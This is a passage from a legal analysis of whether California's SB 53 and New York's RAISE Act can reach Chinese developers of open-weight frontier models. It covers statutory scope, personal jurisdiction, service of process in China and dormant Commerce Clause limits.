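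The remaining test is the general one of a transaction for gain. Companies give weights away for commercial reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, describes open-weight distribution as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent and finds that "the monetization phase has begun". If a Californian cloud company pays Moonshot for the right to sell access to Kimi K3, that is a transaction for gain. A student's free download is much harder to describe that way, even if the developer hopes the student will buy something later.

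Section 191 of the Corporations Code, which sets out when an out-of-state corporation must register with California, is narrower still. It requires repeated transactions in the state and excludes interstate and foreign commerce. Selling API access from Beijing to a customer in San Francisco is foreign commerce, so even a paid service with many California customers might not meet this test. A parent company does not meet it merely because a subsidiary does business in California.

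None of these definitions clearly covers a developer that only uploads weights. If a court adopted one of them for SB 53, such developers would be exempt, and the corporate definition could also exempt some that sell access. There is a good argument against borrowing any of them, because SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, and it defines deployment to include letting people copy the model. A test based on sales or tax would exclude conduct that the Legislature expressly described.

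### "Deployed" and "operating" in New York

Under section 1425, the RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A model trained in Hangzhou is not developed in New York, so the Act covers it only if it is deployed or operating there at least in part.

"Operating" could refer to anyone's use of the model. On that reading, if a bank in Manhattan downloaded a Chinese frontier model and ran it on its own servers, the model would be operating in New York and the bank's act would bring the developer under the law. The grammar supports this reading, because section 1425 describes what the model is doing and does not mention who runs it. Section 1428, by contrast, bars a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a model in the state without filing a statement. The drafters could have worded section 1425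 the same way if they had meant to cover only the developer's own acts.

Under the narrower interpretation, the developer itself must operate the model in New York. The word would still have a purpose, since it would cover a company that ran an unreleased model for its own staff on computers there. Under the broader interpretation, one person running the model in Buffalo could bring its developer under New York law without the developer's knowledge. Almost any popular open model will be running somewhere in the state, so section 1425 would hardly limit the law's coverage of open weights. New York courts also presume that the state's laws do not apply outside its territory unless the legislature says so, and they would probably hesitate to make a company in China liable because of a stranger's act.

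The broader interpretation would at least be easy to apply, because New York's Attorney General would need only one company willing to confirm that it runs the model in New York. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. The Attorney General would not need to track it.

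The word "deployed" may make this argument unnecessary. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, and uploading it to Hugging Face makes it available to people everywhere, including New York, where Hugging Face has its headquarters. Section 1425 requires deployment only "in part" in the state, which weakens the developer's likely reply that it acted entirely in China and offered the model worldwide without targeting New York.

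*Goshen v. Mutual Life Insurance Company of New York* (2002) also supports the Attorney General. It concerned another part of the General Business Law, which contains the RAISE Act. A man in Florida bought an insurance policy there and claimed that a scheme devised in New York had misled him. New York's highest court rejected his claim because the statute required the deception to take place in New York. The court looked at where the customer dealt with the seller, which was Florida, and gave no weight to where the company made its plans. If the court located deployment the same way, a model would be deployed where people receive it.

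A developer could try to avoid this by excluding New York from its licence. Tencent, another Chinese developer, has released Hunyuan models under licences that exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A similar exclusion would help a developer argue that it never made its model available in New York, though the argument would be weaker if New Yorkers could still download it from the repository. The exclusion would not help if a stranger's use counts as "operating", because someone could ignore the licence and run the model in New York anyway.

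The office in the Department of Financial Services could clarify "deployed" and "operating" in rules made under section 1429, but it does not appear to have issued any such rule. The office is very new. In September, Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A rule would guide developers, but New York courts decide pure questions of statutory meaning largely for themselves.

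Officials have also said little about foreign developers. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James has set up a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, but the announcement does not appear to address companies abroad. California's Attorney General does not appear to have explained how SB 53 applies to them either.

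The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. This could have covered a Chinese model trained on the outputs of an American one, even if its own training used well below 10^26 FLOP. The March 2026 amendment kept the act's broad wording about place but removed the distillation clause, which was the definition most likely to cover a Chinese developer now.

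### New York's disclosure statement

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The codified section takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. If uploading weights counts as deployment in New York, a large Chinese developer must file before it releases them.

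New York would learn more from the statement about DeepSeek's ownership than about Alibaba's. A privately held developer, such as DeepSeek, must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. If the developer's owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, as Alibaba is, the developer has to name only those who hold at least 50% of it. Every large developer must also name three contacts. The main contact must receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies, so New York would have someone to write to even if the company had no premises in the state. The section does not make that person the company's agent for accepting lawsuits.

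The office can penalise a developer for a missing or false statement after notice and a hearing, without going to court. The penalty is $1,000 a day ($365,000 for a full year), plus an amount equal to any unpaid share of costs. This is in addition to other penalties under the law. The statement is a document that the developer must transmit, so the Attorney General could probably also sue over its absence and seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

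It is unclear when the daily penalty would stop for open weights. A company that sells API access can clearly stop deploying its model in New York by withdrawing from the state, but weights uploaded a year ago may still be on Hugging Face for anyone to download, even though the developer has nothing left to do. If "making available" continues for as long as the developer leaves the files there, the developer would need a current statement throughout, renewed every two years. If deployment ends once the upload finishes, the developer would need the statement only at that time. Requiring a "current" statement fits the first reading better, although the two-year renewal makes just as much sense for a company that regularly releases new models.

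New York's penalty clause covers "any person" who develops, deploys or runs a "large frontier model" partly in the state without the required disclosure. The law does not define a large frontier model, and "any person" could include a bank running downloaded weights or a host serving them. But the penalty is for failing to file a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. So a court would probably not fine the bank for the developer's failure to file.

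The office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so a missing company will be easy to notice. Its absence could also mean that it has no model above the threshold. Large developers share the office's costs, so those that file may have to pay more if foreign developers don't.

### The three release patterns

For a weights-only release above the thresholds, New York has a stronger claim than California. The territorial limit in New York's law states what the law covers, including a model trained elsewhere and deployed partly in New York. The Attorney General there would mainly have to show that an upload available to New Yorkers counts as deployment in the state. SB 53 has no territorial limit, so Morrison Foerster and Gluck both treat it as potentially the broader law, but California's Attorney General would first have to persuade a court to infer that it covers a foreign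 developer at all. California's case would be strongest over a missing transparency report and weakest over the developer's internal use of its model in China.

Both statutes are much easier to apply to a developer that also offers a paid service. A developer that sells API access to customers in Los Angeles and Brooklyn makes its model available there, even if the model runs on computers in Asia. But the service counts only if the model behind it is a frontier model, so Alibaba's position depends on the training compute of Qwen4-Max, which is unknown.

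Closing the paid service would not clearly free a developer from either law. It would still be a frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model, and people in both states may still be able to download its weights. But closing the service would remove the strongest evidence of deployment, leaving the question of whether uploading the weights counts as deployment.

How much a local presence counts depends on what the company does there. A data centre in California that runs the model for customers or staff would be a strong connection under SB 53. If staff used the model there, the duty to send summaries about internal use would probably apply too. An office that sells unrelated products would count for much less. Alibaba's stock-market listing in New York does not meet section 1425, because listing shares is not developing, deploying or operating a model.

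Both laws add up affiliates' revenue, but they place the duties on the person that trained the model. A subsidiary with a data centre in California does not become a frontier developer just because its parent trained a frontier model in Hangzhou. However, the subsidiary's work could still show that the parent made the model available in California.

The same rule exempts downstream users, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A Californian start-up that downloads a Chinese frontier model and fine-tunes it with a small amount of computing is not a frontier developer, nor is a cloud company that only hosts the model. If SB 53 or the RAISE Act does not cover the original developer, nobody else has to publish a framework or a transparency report for the model.

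## Can a California or New York court hear a case against a developer abroad?

Even if SB 53 or the RAISE Act covers a Chinese developer, the state's Attorney General must still find a court with personal jurisdiction over the company. This should be fairly easy if the developer sells access to its model in the state. It is much harder if the developer only uploads weights, especially in New York, which limits its courts' jurisdiction more than the Constitution does.

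### What the Constitution requires

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking anyone's property without due process of law. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court has held that this bars a state's courts from entering judgment against an out-of-state company that lacks "minimum contacts" with the state. American courts apply the same test to companies based abroad.

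Under general jurisdiction, a court can hear any claim against a company, even about events elsewhere, if the company is "at home" in the state. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) that a company is normally at home where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. DeepSeek and Moonshot are at home in China. Alibaba's parent company is a Cayman Islands corporation run from China, and neither its New York listing nor its group's Californian data centres would make it at home in those states.

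A state can also make companies consent to general jurisdiction as a condition of doing business there. The Supreme Court upheld such a law from Pennsylvania in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023). *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, a Texas Law Review article, calls the decision a significant extension of general jurisdiction. California and New York have no such law, and New York's highest court held in *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021) that a company does not consent merely by registering in the state.

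The states would therefore need specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with the company's activities in the state. The test has three requirements, as set out in the Ninth Circuit's *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a decision of the federal appeals court for California and other western states:

- The company must have deliberately directed its activities at the state or done business there. Contacts that arise by chance do not count.
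- The claim must arise out of those contacts or relate to them.
- Hearing the case must be fair. Once the plaintiff has shown the other two requirements, the company must make a compelling case that it would be unfair.

A large developer is unlikely to avoid jurisdiction by arguing that it would be unfair. To judge fairness, courts consider the burden on the defendant, the state's interest, any conflict with another country's sovereignty and whether the plaintiff could sue elsewhere. China's interest in supervising its own companies would weigh in the developer's favor. But California has a strong interest in enforcing its safety law, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to enforce it. The harder questions are whether the developer deliberately dealt with the state and whether the claim relates to those dealings.

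### From machines and cars to websites

The U.S. Supreme Court case *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011) involved a British company that sold metal-shearing machines through an independent American distributor. One of the machines seriously injured Robert Nicastro's hand in New Jersey. The company wanted to sell throughout the United States and attended trade shows in several states, but none in New Jersey, where at most four of its machines ended up.

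Six of the nine justices agreed that New Jersey could not hear the case, but they gave different reasons. Four wrote that a company must target the particular state, and that predicting its goods will arrive there is generally not enough. Justices Breyer and Alito relied on the narrower ground that a single sale was too little. Breyer asked what "targeting" would mean for a company that sells to the whole world from its website, and left the question open. Lower courts often treat his opinion as controlling, which helps a state that can show a regular flow of a product to its residents.

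In *Ford*, the Court held that a claim can "relate to" a company's contacts with a state without arising from them. Two people had accidents in Ford cars, one in Montana and one in Minnesota. Ford had first sold those cars in Washington and North Dakota, and it argued that the accident states had no jurisdiction because its activities there had not caused the claims. The Court found jurisdiction because Ford had systematically served both markets, advertising, selling and servicing the same models there. It expressly declined to address internet transactions.

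The Ninth Circuit considered online conduct in *Briskin*. Brandon Briskin bought sportswear on his phone in California without knowing that Shopify, a Canadian company, was processing the payment for the shop. He alleged that Shopify installed tracking software on his phone, built a profile of him and sold the data. Shopify replied that it treated customers everywhere alike and that only 8% of its merchants were in California. Ten of the eleven judges held that California could hear the case. The majority overruled earlier decisions that had required a company to single out the state, because that requirement would let a company operating in all fifty states avoid being sued in almost all of them. But it kept the rule that having a website people in the state can open is not enough. The plaintiff must show "something more", and here Shopify knew that Briskin's phone was in California when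 it installed the software.

In *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, law professor Goldman objects that the Ninth Circuit's Shopify ruling does not explain how a company could avoid jurisdiction in California, or whether a company that targets every place should be treated differently from one that targets no particular place. He also reports that when the case returned to the trial court, the judge found no violation of California law, so Shopify could be sued in California and still win there.

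A case from Vermont is closer to what an attorney general would bring against an AI developer. Vermont sued Meta in 2023, alleging that the company knowingly made Instagram addictive to teenagers. Meta argued that neither the company nor the app's design had specific ties to the state, while Vermont pointed to the app's many teenage users there, according to Fortune (2026). Vermont's highest court let the case proceed, reasoning that a company that deliberately uses a state's market for its own gain can expect to be sued there over that business, as Claims Journal's *US Supreme Court Denies Meta's Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in May 2026. In 2025, it had also declined to hear a case about an online seller's "virtual presence", according to Simson's *Justices Nix E-Commerce Co.'s 'Minimum Contacts' Suit*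 (2025). These refusals set no precedent, so state courts still have no clear national rule for online conduct.

### Uploading weights for Californians

California courts can hear a case against a foreign developer whenever the Constitution allows it. The Attorney General would probably sue in state court, and the developer usually could not move the case to federal court, because a state is not a "citizen" under the federal rules for disputes between citizens of different states or countries. The choice of court matters because *Briskin* binds federal trial judges in California but not state courts. State courts must follow the California Supreme Court, whose closest decision favours the developer.

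That decision is *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002). Matthew Pavlovich, a student in Indiana, ran a website for an open-source project to play DVDs on Linux computers. The site offered the source code of DeCSS, which defeated DVD copy protection. An industry association sued him in California for misusing trade secrets, arguing that he knew the code would harm the film and computer industries there. The court dismissed the case by four votes to three because the site only posted information, nothing about it was directed at California, and there was no evidence that any Californian had downloaded the code from it.

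A developer that only uploads weights could make much the same argument. It posts the files on one website, on the same terms for everyone. It has no customers or advertising in California and does not learn who downloads the model. Unlike Shopify, it installs nothing on anyone's device. If someone in San Diego runs the model, that is the user's decision, not the developer's.

The Attorney General would answer that Pavlovich was a student with a hobby, whereas a large frontier developer repeatedly supplies a commercial-grade product to a market it knows well. In *Keeton v. Hustler* (1984), the Supreme Court let New Hampshire courts hear a libel case against a national magazine because it circulated regularly in the state, even though it sold less than 1% of its American copies there. The Attorney General could also show how the developer sought American users, for example by writing instructions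 in English or working with American cloud companies before the launch. In an earlier case that *Briskin* discusses, a Hong Kong video site had arranged for its pages to load faster in the United States, and the Ninth Circuit took this as evidence that the site sought an American audience.

*UMG Recordings v. Kurbanov* (2020) also helps the state. Tofig Kurbanov, working from Russia, ran two websites that let people extract the sound from online videos and download it for free. About half a million people in Virginia used them in a year. The federal appeals court for Virginia held that courts in Virginia could hear the record companies' copyright claims. It treated the visits as commercial because Kurbanov earned money from advertisers and collected data from visitors.

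Hustler and Meta both earned income from their audiences, but a weights-only developer has no such income from California. The state could argue that the developer gains reputation and future customers, but Pavlovich presumably hoped his project would attract users too. On present law, the developer probably has the better case in California's state courts. Its advantage is not large, because *Pavlovich* is over twenty years old and rested partly on the absence of any known Californian downloads. Hugging Face shows a model's total downloads but not their locations, so the Attorney General would probably ask the court to order disclosure of the location records before deciding on jurisdiction.

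Screening the people who download a model could make its developer easier to sue. Hugging Face lets publishers require users to share contact details and wait for approval before downloading. A developer that manually approved thousands of Californian users could hardly claim not to know where its model was going. One that blocked downloads from California would have a much stronger defence.

The evidence is more complicated if most Californian users run a copy that someone else compressed and re-uploaded, because the original developer did not choose that route into the state. Sellers of physical goods raise the same objection. In December 2025, a retailer asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a seller can be sued in a state merely because it could foresee that third parties would carry its products there, according to SCOTUSblog's *Westforth Sports, Inc. v. City of Chicago*.

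Jurisdiction also depends on which duty the developer has broken. A missing transparency report relates directly to the model's release, but missing summaries of how the developer uses its model in China have little to do with downloads in California. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, made a similar argument in support of Meta, saying that Vermont was suing Meta over design decisions unconnected to its advertising in the state. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, but the argument is stronger for a model that nobody outside its developer can use.

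### Why New York is harder

New York's courts need authority under a state statute as well as the Constitution. The relevant part of section 302 of the Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR 302) covers a defendant that "transacts any business within the state" or contracts anywhere to supply goods or services there. The claim must arise from that transaction. Another part covers torts committed elsewhere that cause injury in New York, but failing to publish a report is probably not a tort.

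Courts applying New York law distinguish between posting something online that New Yorkers can see and doing business with them. In *Best Van Lines v. Walker* (2007), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that a man in Iowa had not transacted business in New York by criticising a New York moving company on his website, where people in New York could read it. In *Paterno v. Laser Spine Institute* (2014), a New Yorker found a Florida surgical centre through an online advertisement and travelled there for treatment. New York's highest court ruled that the state's courts could not hear his malpractice claim, partly because the centre's website only gave information.

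A download gives the user more than information, but the developer does not negotiate with the user, take payment or promise to supply anything. An open licence mainly gives permission to use the files, so it does not look much like a contract to supply goods or services.

The developer's dealings with Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, may be better evidence. In *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2012), a bank with no American branches had used an account at another bank in New York to send dozens of payments for an organisation allegedly linked to Hezbollah. New York's highest court held that this repeated, deliberate use of the account counted as transacting business, and that victims of rocket attacks in Israel could sue over it. The Attorney General could compare each upload to one of those payments. The developer would reply that it chose Hugging Face because everyone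 uses it, that the files may be stored in other states and that it gained nothing from the repository being in New York. A court would probably accept that reply unless the developer also had a paid agreement with the repository.

*Briskin* would not help much either. Farrugia's *Beyond Borders* (2025) found that no federal appeals court outside the Ninth Circuit had formally adopted it by August 2025. Even if New York's courts adopted it, it would not widen CPLR 302, because it interprets the Constitution.

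### Why *Fuld v. PLO* does not help the states

In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank to sue the PLO and the Palestinian Authority in New York. Under a 2019 federal statute, the two organisations accepted the jurisdiction of American courts if they made payments to the families of people who died attacking Americans, or did certain activities in the United States. The Court upheld the statute even though it did not require the usual minimum contacts.

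The Fifth Amendment limits the federal government, and the Fourteenth limits the states. The minimum-contacts test exists partly to stop states from intruding on one another, which is not a concern when Congress acts for the whole country. In *Fuld*, the Supreme Court therefore loosened the Fifth Amendment's limits on jurisdiction but not the Fourteenth's. An attorney general who sues under SB 53 or the RAISE Act is enforcing state law, so the older, stricter Fourteenth Amendment test applies.

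Suing in federal court would not change this, because federal courts normally follow the jurisdictional limits of the state where they sit. A federal rule lets them count a foreign company's contacts with the whole United States if no single state has jurisdiction, but only for claims under federal law. The four justices in *Nicastro* foresaw that a company might be subject to the jurisdiction of United States courts but not of any particular state's courts. California and New York cannot make open-weight developers subject to jurisdiction on this basis, but Congress probably could, for example through a federal AI law with its own jurisdiction clause.

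### Selling access in the state

A paid service removes most of these difficulties. The developer takes money from people in the state, usually knows their location from their billing and internet addresses, and can refuse to serve them. In *Snowney v. Harrah's* (2005), the California Supreme Court allowed a Californian to sue a group of Nevada hotels that advertised in California and took bookings from there through a website and a telephone line. A developer with a steady income from Californian subscribers would be unlikely to persuade a court that its case was different.

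New York's courts could also hear a case against such a developer. *American Girl v. Zembrka* (2024) concerned a seller in China that offered counterfeit dolls online. It accepted orders and payment for delivery to New York, then cancelled the orders and refunded the money after the doll company sued. The Second Circuit held that the seller had transacted business in New York even though it never shipped the goods. An API subscription also involves an order and a payment, and the developer delivers the service.

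*Ford* would then help a state sue over the free weights. If Moonshot sells subscriptions to a model in California and also uploads the model's weights, a claim about the upload relates to the market Moonshot serves there, even if the user downloaded the weights and never paid. But the Court did not decide whether a state's courts can hear a claim about a product that the company markets only elsewhere. If the claim concerned a free Qwen model that Alibaba's paid service did not offer, Alibaba could argue that the paid service was irrelevant.

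Payments from hosts could have a similar effect. A developer that signs a revenue-sharing agreement with a Californian cloud company has deliberately entered the state's market, and a failure to publish a transparency report for the model covered by the agreement clearly relates to that deal. The same agreement would be weaker support for jurisdiction in New York if the host had no operations there.

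Closing a paid service does not erase a developer's past contacts with the state. A court could still hear a claim about a model that the developer sold there last year. For a new model released only as weights after the service closed, the Attorney General would have to rely largely on the weights-only arguments.

### When a subsidiary's contacts count

A subsidiary is a separate company in law, so a California court does not gain jurisdiction over Alibaba's parent company merely because the group owns a company there. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine plaintiffs sued the German car maker in California over its Argentine subsidiary's alleged part in killings and torture during the 1970s and 1980s. They based jurisdiction on the California business of Daimler's American subsidiary. The Supreme Court rejected the case because that business did not make Daimler "at home" in California,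 even if it counted as Daimler's own.

A state can use a subsidiary's contacts to establish specific jurisdiction over its parent in two main ways. It can show that the companies are really one, for example because they mix their money and ignore corporate formalities. Courts rarely accept this, and ordinary supervision by a parent is not enough. The state has a better chance if it can show that the subsidiary acted as the parent's agent. Under *Kreutter v. McFadden Oil* (1988), New York attributes an agent's acts in the state to a defendant if the agent acted for the defendant's benefit, with its knowledge and consent, and under some degree of its control. If a parent in Hangzhou told its American subsidiary to promote a new Qwen model to developers in Brooklyn, the parent would probably have transacted business in New York itself.

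California may not require control. In *Audi AG v. L.W.*, a state appeals court allowed a suit against the German manufacturer, which sold its cars abroad to an American distributor that resold them in California. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Audi AG v. L.W*). *Audi AG v. L.W* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Audi, criticizes the ruling for allowing suits against a company merely because it placed a product in the "stream of commerce". A developer that licensed its model to an American distributor for sale in California would face the same argument.

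The subsidiary's work must still relate to the claim, as it would if the subsidiary ran the model in a Californian data centre. Alibaba's stock listing relates only to claims about its shares, such as the New York shareholder suit it agreed in 2024 to settle for $433.5 million.

Moving the AI business into a new company would not necessarily stop a court from counting the old company's contacts with the state. New York's highest court has held that a company that takes over all of another's assets and liabilities can be subject to jurisdiction in New York because the other company was, as Ward & Berry's *When Liability Travels* explains.

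### Delivering the papers in China

The Attorney General must also formally deliver the lawsuit to the developer, a step called service of process. China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending court papers abroad in civil and commercial cases. The Attorney General would send the papers, with a Chinese translation, to China's Ministry of Justice, the country's central authority under the treaty, and a Chinese court would deliver them. This can take many months. China has objected to service by post, so the Attorney General could not serve a developer in Hangzhou by courier.

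The ministry could refuse, because the treaty lets a country reject a request it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security. China might also say that a state government's claim for penalties is not a civil or commercial matter. American judges have disagreed about whether they can then allow service by email. In *Smart Study v. Acuteye-Us* (2022), a federal judge in New York held that the treaty did not permit email service on defendants in China.

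Companies can agree by contract to simpler methods of notice. In *Rockefeller v. SinoType* (2020), the California Supreme Court upheld notice to a Chinese company by email and courier because the company's contract provided for it. The ruling let stand a judgment of about $414 million. But an attorney general normally has no such contract with the developer.

The treaty applies only when the papers have to go abroad, so serving a local subsidiary can make it unnecessary. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed service on the German company through its American subsidiary because Illinois law treated the subsidiary as its agent for that purpose. A California appeals court reached a similar result for a Japanese manufacturer in *Yamaha v. Superior Court* (2009). The states could therefore serve Alibaba much more quickly than DeepSeek or Moonshot. They could also hand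 the papers to a senior officer of DeepSeek or Moonshot who was visiting the United States, but that would not create jurisdiction over the company.

### If the developer stays away

A developer that receives the papers can appear in court solely to contest jurisdiction. If it loses, it generally cannot contest jurisdiction again in another court. If it does not respond, the Attorney General can ask for a default judgment, which a court gives without a trial. The treaty allows a default judgment once the court has proof of service, or without a certificate of service if at least six months have passed since the Attorney General sent the papers and every reasonable effort to get a certificate has failed.

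If the developer defaulted, the court would usually treat the state's factual allegations as admitted, including its estimate of the compute. This would help the state establish that the model's training took more than 10^26 operations, which might otherwise be very hard to prove. The court could still ask for supporting evidence before setting a penalty.

When the state tries to enforce a default judgment, a defendant that never appeared can still argue that the court had no jurisdiction over it. A weights-only developer with no American assets might therefore prefer not to appear and to raise that argument only at enforcement. Kurbanov instead contested jurisdiction up to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear his case. He then stopped cooperating, and in 2022 the trial court entered a default judgment against him for about $83 million.

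## Do the Constitution and federal policy let states regulate foreign developers?

Even if a court has authority over a developer, the developer can argue that the Constitution forbids the state from applying its law. California and New York would probably defeat that argument if they fined a Chinese company for offering a frontier model to their residents without the required reports. They would find it much harder to demand reports about models the company uses only in China. Congress is a bigger threat to the two state laws than the courts are, because it can override both, and two draft bills in 2026 would do so.

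### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign countries and among the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this also limits the states, even on subjects where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group called the American Innovators Network, divides it into three rules:

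- A state may not discriminate against outside businesses to protect its own.
- A state may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Lawyers call this Pike balancing, after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court stopped Arizona from forcing a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state.
- A state may not regulate certain transactions that take place wholly outside its borders.

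*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) narrowed the third rule. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Most of the affected farms are in other states, and producers argued that a state cannot pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that argument. Many ordinary state laws affect business elsewhere, and the older cases the producers cited struck down laws that tied a product's price in one state to its price in another.

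The producers also lost under Pike balancing, although they alleged the law would raise their costs by 9.2%, or as much as $348 million in total. Four justices found the burden too small, partly because a farmer could convert the whole farm to comply, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. Three, including two of those four, thought judges cannot weigh money against animal welfare. But six justices wanted to keep the test, so companies can still challenge state laws under it.

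The decision did not settle whether a state may directly regulate conduct elsewhere, rather than sales within its borders. The Court suggested that such a law might violate the Constitution's structure, particularly if the conduct does no harm in the state. Federal appeals courts have struck down a few laws of this kind. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit rejected the part of a California law that required royalties on art that California residents sold in other states. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit rejected Minnesota's limits on the prices that drug makers charged wholesalers outside Minnesota.

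Even critics of state regulation accept that the doctrine has weakened. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Adams and colleagues (2025) advised the Justice Department to rely wherever possible on federal statutes that displace state law. Congress has passed no such statute for AI models.

### The arguments over the frontier laws

Discrimination against outsiders is not the main complaint about the frontier laws. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue against these laws for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but they concede that few state AI proposals explicitly discriminate. SB 53's heaviest duties fall largely on companies headquartered in California, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

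They object mainly to the burden, especially on developers of open models. A developer that gives its model away cannot pass its costs on to customers, and it cannot easily keep the model out of one state, since a licence that excludes New York would be easy to ignore. Arnold & Porter likewise considers a law most vulnerable when a company cannot avoid it by leaving the state's market. Developers of open-weight models are in that position because, unlike a pig farmer who can stop shipping to California, they cannot keep copies of their weights out of the state once the weights are public.

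But the burden itself is small. Perault and Ramaswamy were writing about the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, which required developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The final law mostly requires disclosure, and its heaviest duties fall on large developers, not on the start-ups they worried about. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, using the chip speeds from earlier and assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. Five full-time compliance staff at $300,000 each would add about 1% to that. The pork producers lost their case even though they alleged a far larger cost increase.

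A developer can also publish the same report worldwide without making a separate model for California. This weakens an objection that Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, raises in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*. He argues that companies cannot train a different frontier model for each state, so a state that changes how they train changes the product everywhere. That would be a serious problem for a law that dictated training methods, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. A developer must follow its published safety framework, but it writes that framework itself.

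A law that is cheap to obey on its own could still become burdensome if many states passed different versions. In the post *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, Vanderbilt law student Farlow finds no discrimination in the main state AI laws but warns that a messy enough patchwork could halt AI development. So far the frontier laws are too similar for that. The laws in California, New York and now Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Where California and New York differ, as on the deadline for reporting incidents, a company can usually comply with both laws by meeting the stricter rule.

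The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* defends state AI laws more generally. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down New York's restrictions on online adult content because publishers could not tell which of their readers were in New York. Today companies can locate their users and adjust their services state by state, so they can comply with one state's law without changing the service everywhere. The essay also argues that state AI laws generally treat local and outside firms alike and do not regulate conduct wholly outside the state.

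This works well for an API, which a developer can switch off in one state, but less well for weights. A developer can screen the first download by location but can't control later copies. The claim about outside conduct is also too favorable to SB 53, whose text has no territorial limit.

### Does New York's territorial clause help?

The RAISE Act's limit to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York helps the state defend the law only if courts read the limit narrowly. Arnold & Porter thinks states have a relatively strong legal position when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders. If the clause covers only developers that themselves offer the model to New Yorkers, it looks much like California's pork law, which applies to sales in California.

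The broad reading of "operating", under which a stranger's use in New York is enough, would make the law easier to challenge under the Constitution. The law would then closely match a hypothetical one that Arnold & Porter singles out as vulnerable. That hypothetical law would cover a tool whenever anyone used it in the state, even if it had arrived through people the developer did not control. Perault and Ramaswamy object to the RAISE Act on the same ground. But courts prefer to read statutes in ways that avoid serious constitutional problems, so this objection would more likely lead a court to adopt the narrow reading than to strike down the law.

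The same principle would help California, because a court could limit SB 53 to models available to Californians, which would remove most of the constitutional difficulty. The duty to summarize risks from internal use would remain the hardest to defend. If a company uses an unreleased model only in Beijing, California would have to show that the use threatens people in California. It might manage this for a model that could carry out cyberattacks or escape its developer's control, since the harm could easily cross borders, but it would need evidence about the particular model.

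### What is different about a foreign company

Foreign companies can also challenge state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, but being foreign is not enough to win. Duck and goose farmers from Quebec challenged California's ban on selling foie gras from force-fed birds, and the Ninth Circuit rejected their Commerce Clause arguments in 2022. The law applied to sales in California and treated local and foreign producers alike.

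A foreign company has a further argument under *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979). Local governments in California had taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers, which were in the state only briefly and which Japan already taxed in full. The Supreme Court struck down the tax after adding two questions to the usual Commerce Clause test for taxes. It asked whether the tax increased the risk that several countries would tax the same property, and whether it would prevent the federal government from "speaking with one voice" in foreign trade.

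The Court later made the one-voice test much harder to use. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), it upheld California's use of multinational groups' worldwide income to calculate their state tax. Foreign governments had protested, Britain had passed a law allowing it to retaliate, and American presidents had opposed the method. But the Court left the matter to Congress, which had known about the practice for years and had not banned it. Executive policy statements without the force of law were not enough to invalidate the tax.

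*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to SB 53 in one way, because it concerned a disclosure law. To help Holocaust survivors and their families claim unpaid money, California required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. But the President had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France to resolve such claims through voluntary settlements and an international commission. The Court struck down California's law, five votes to four, because it interfered with that policy.

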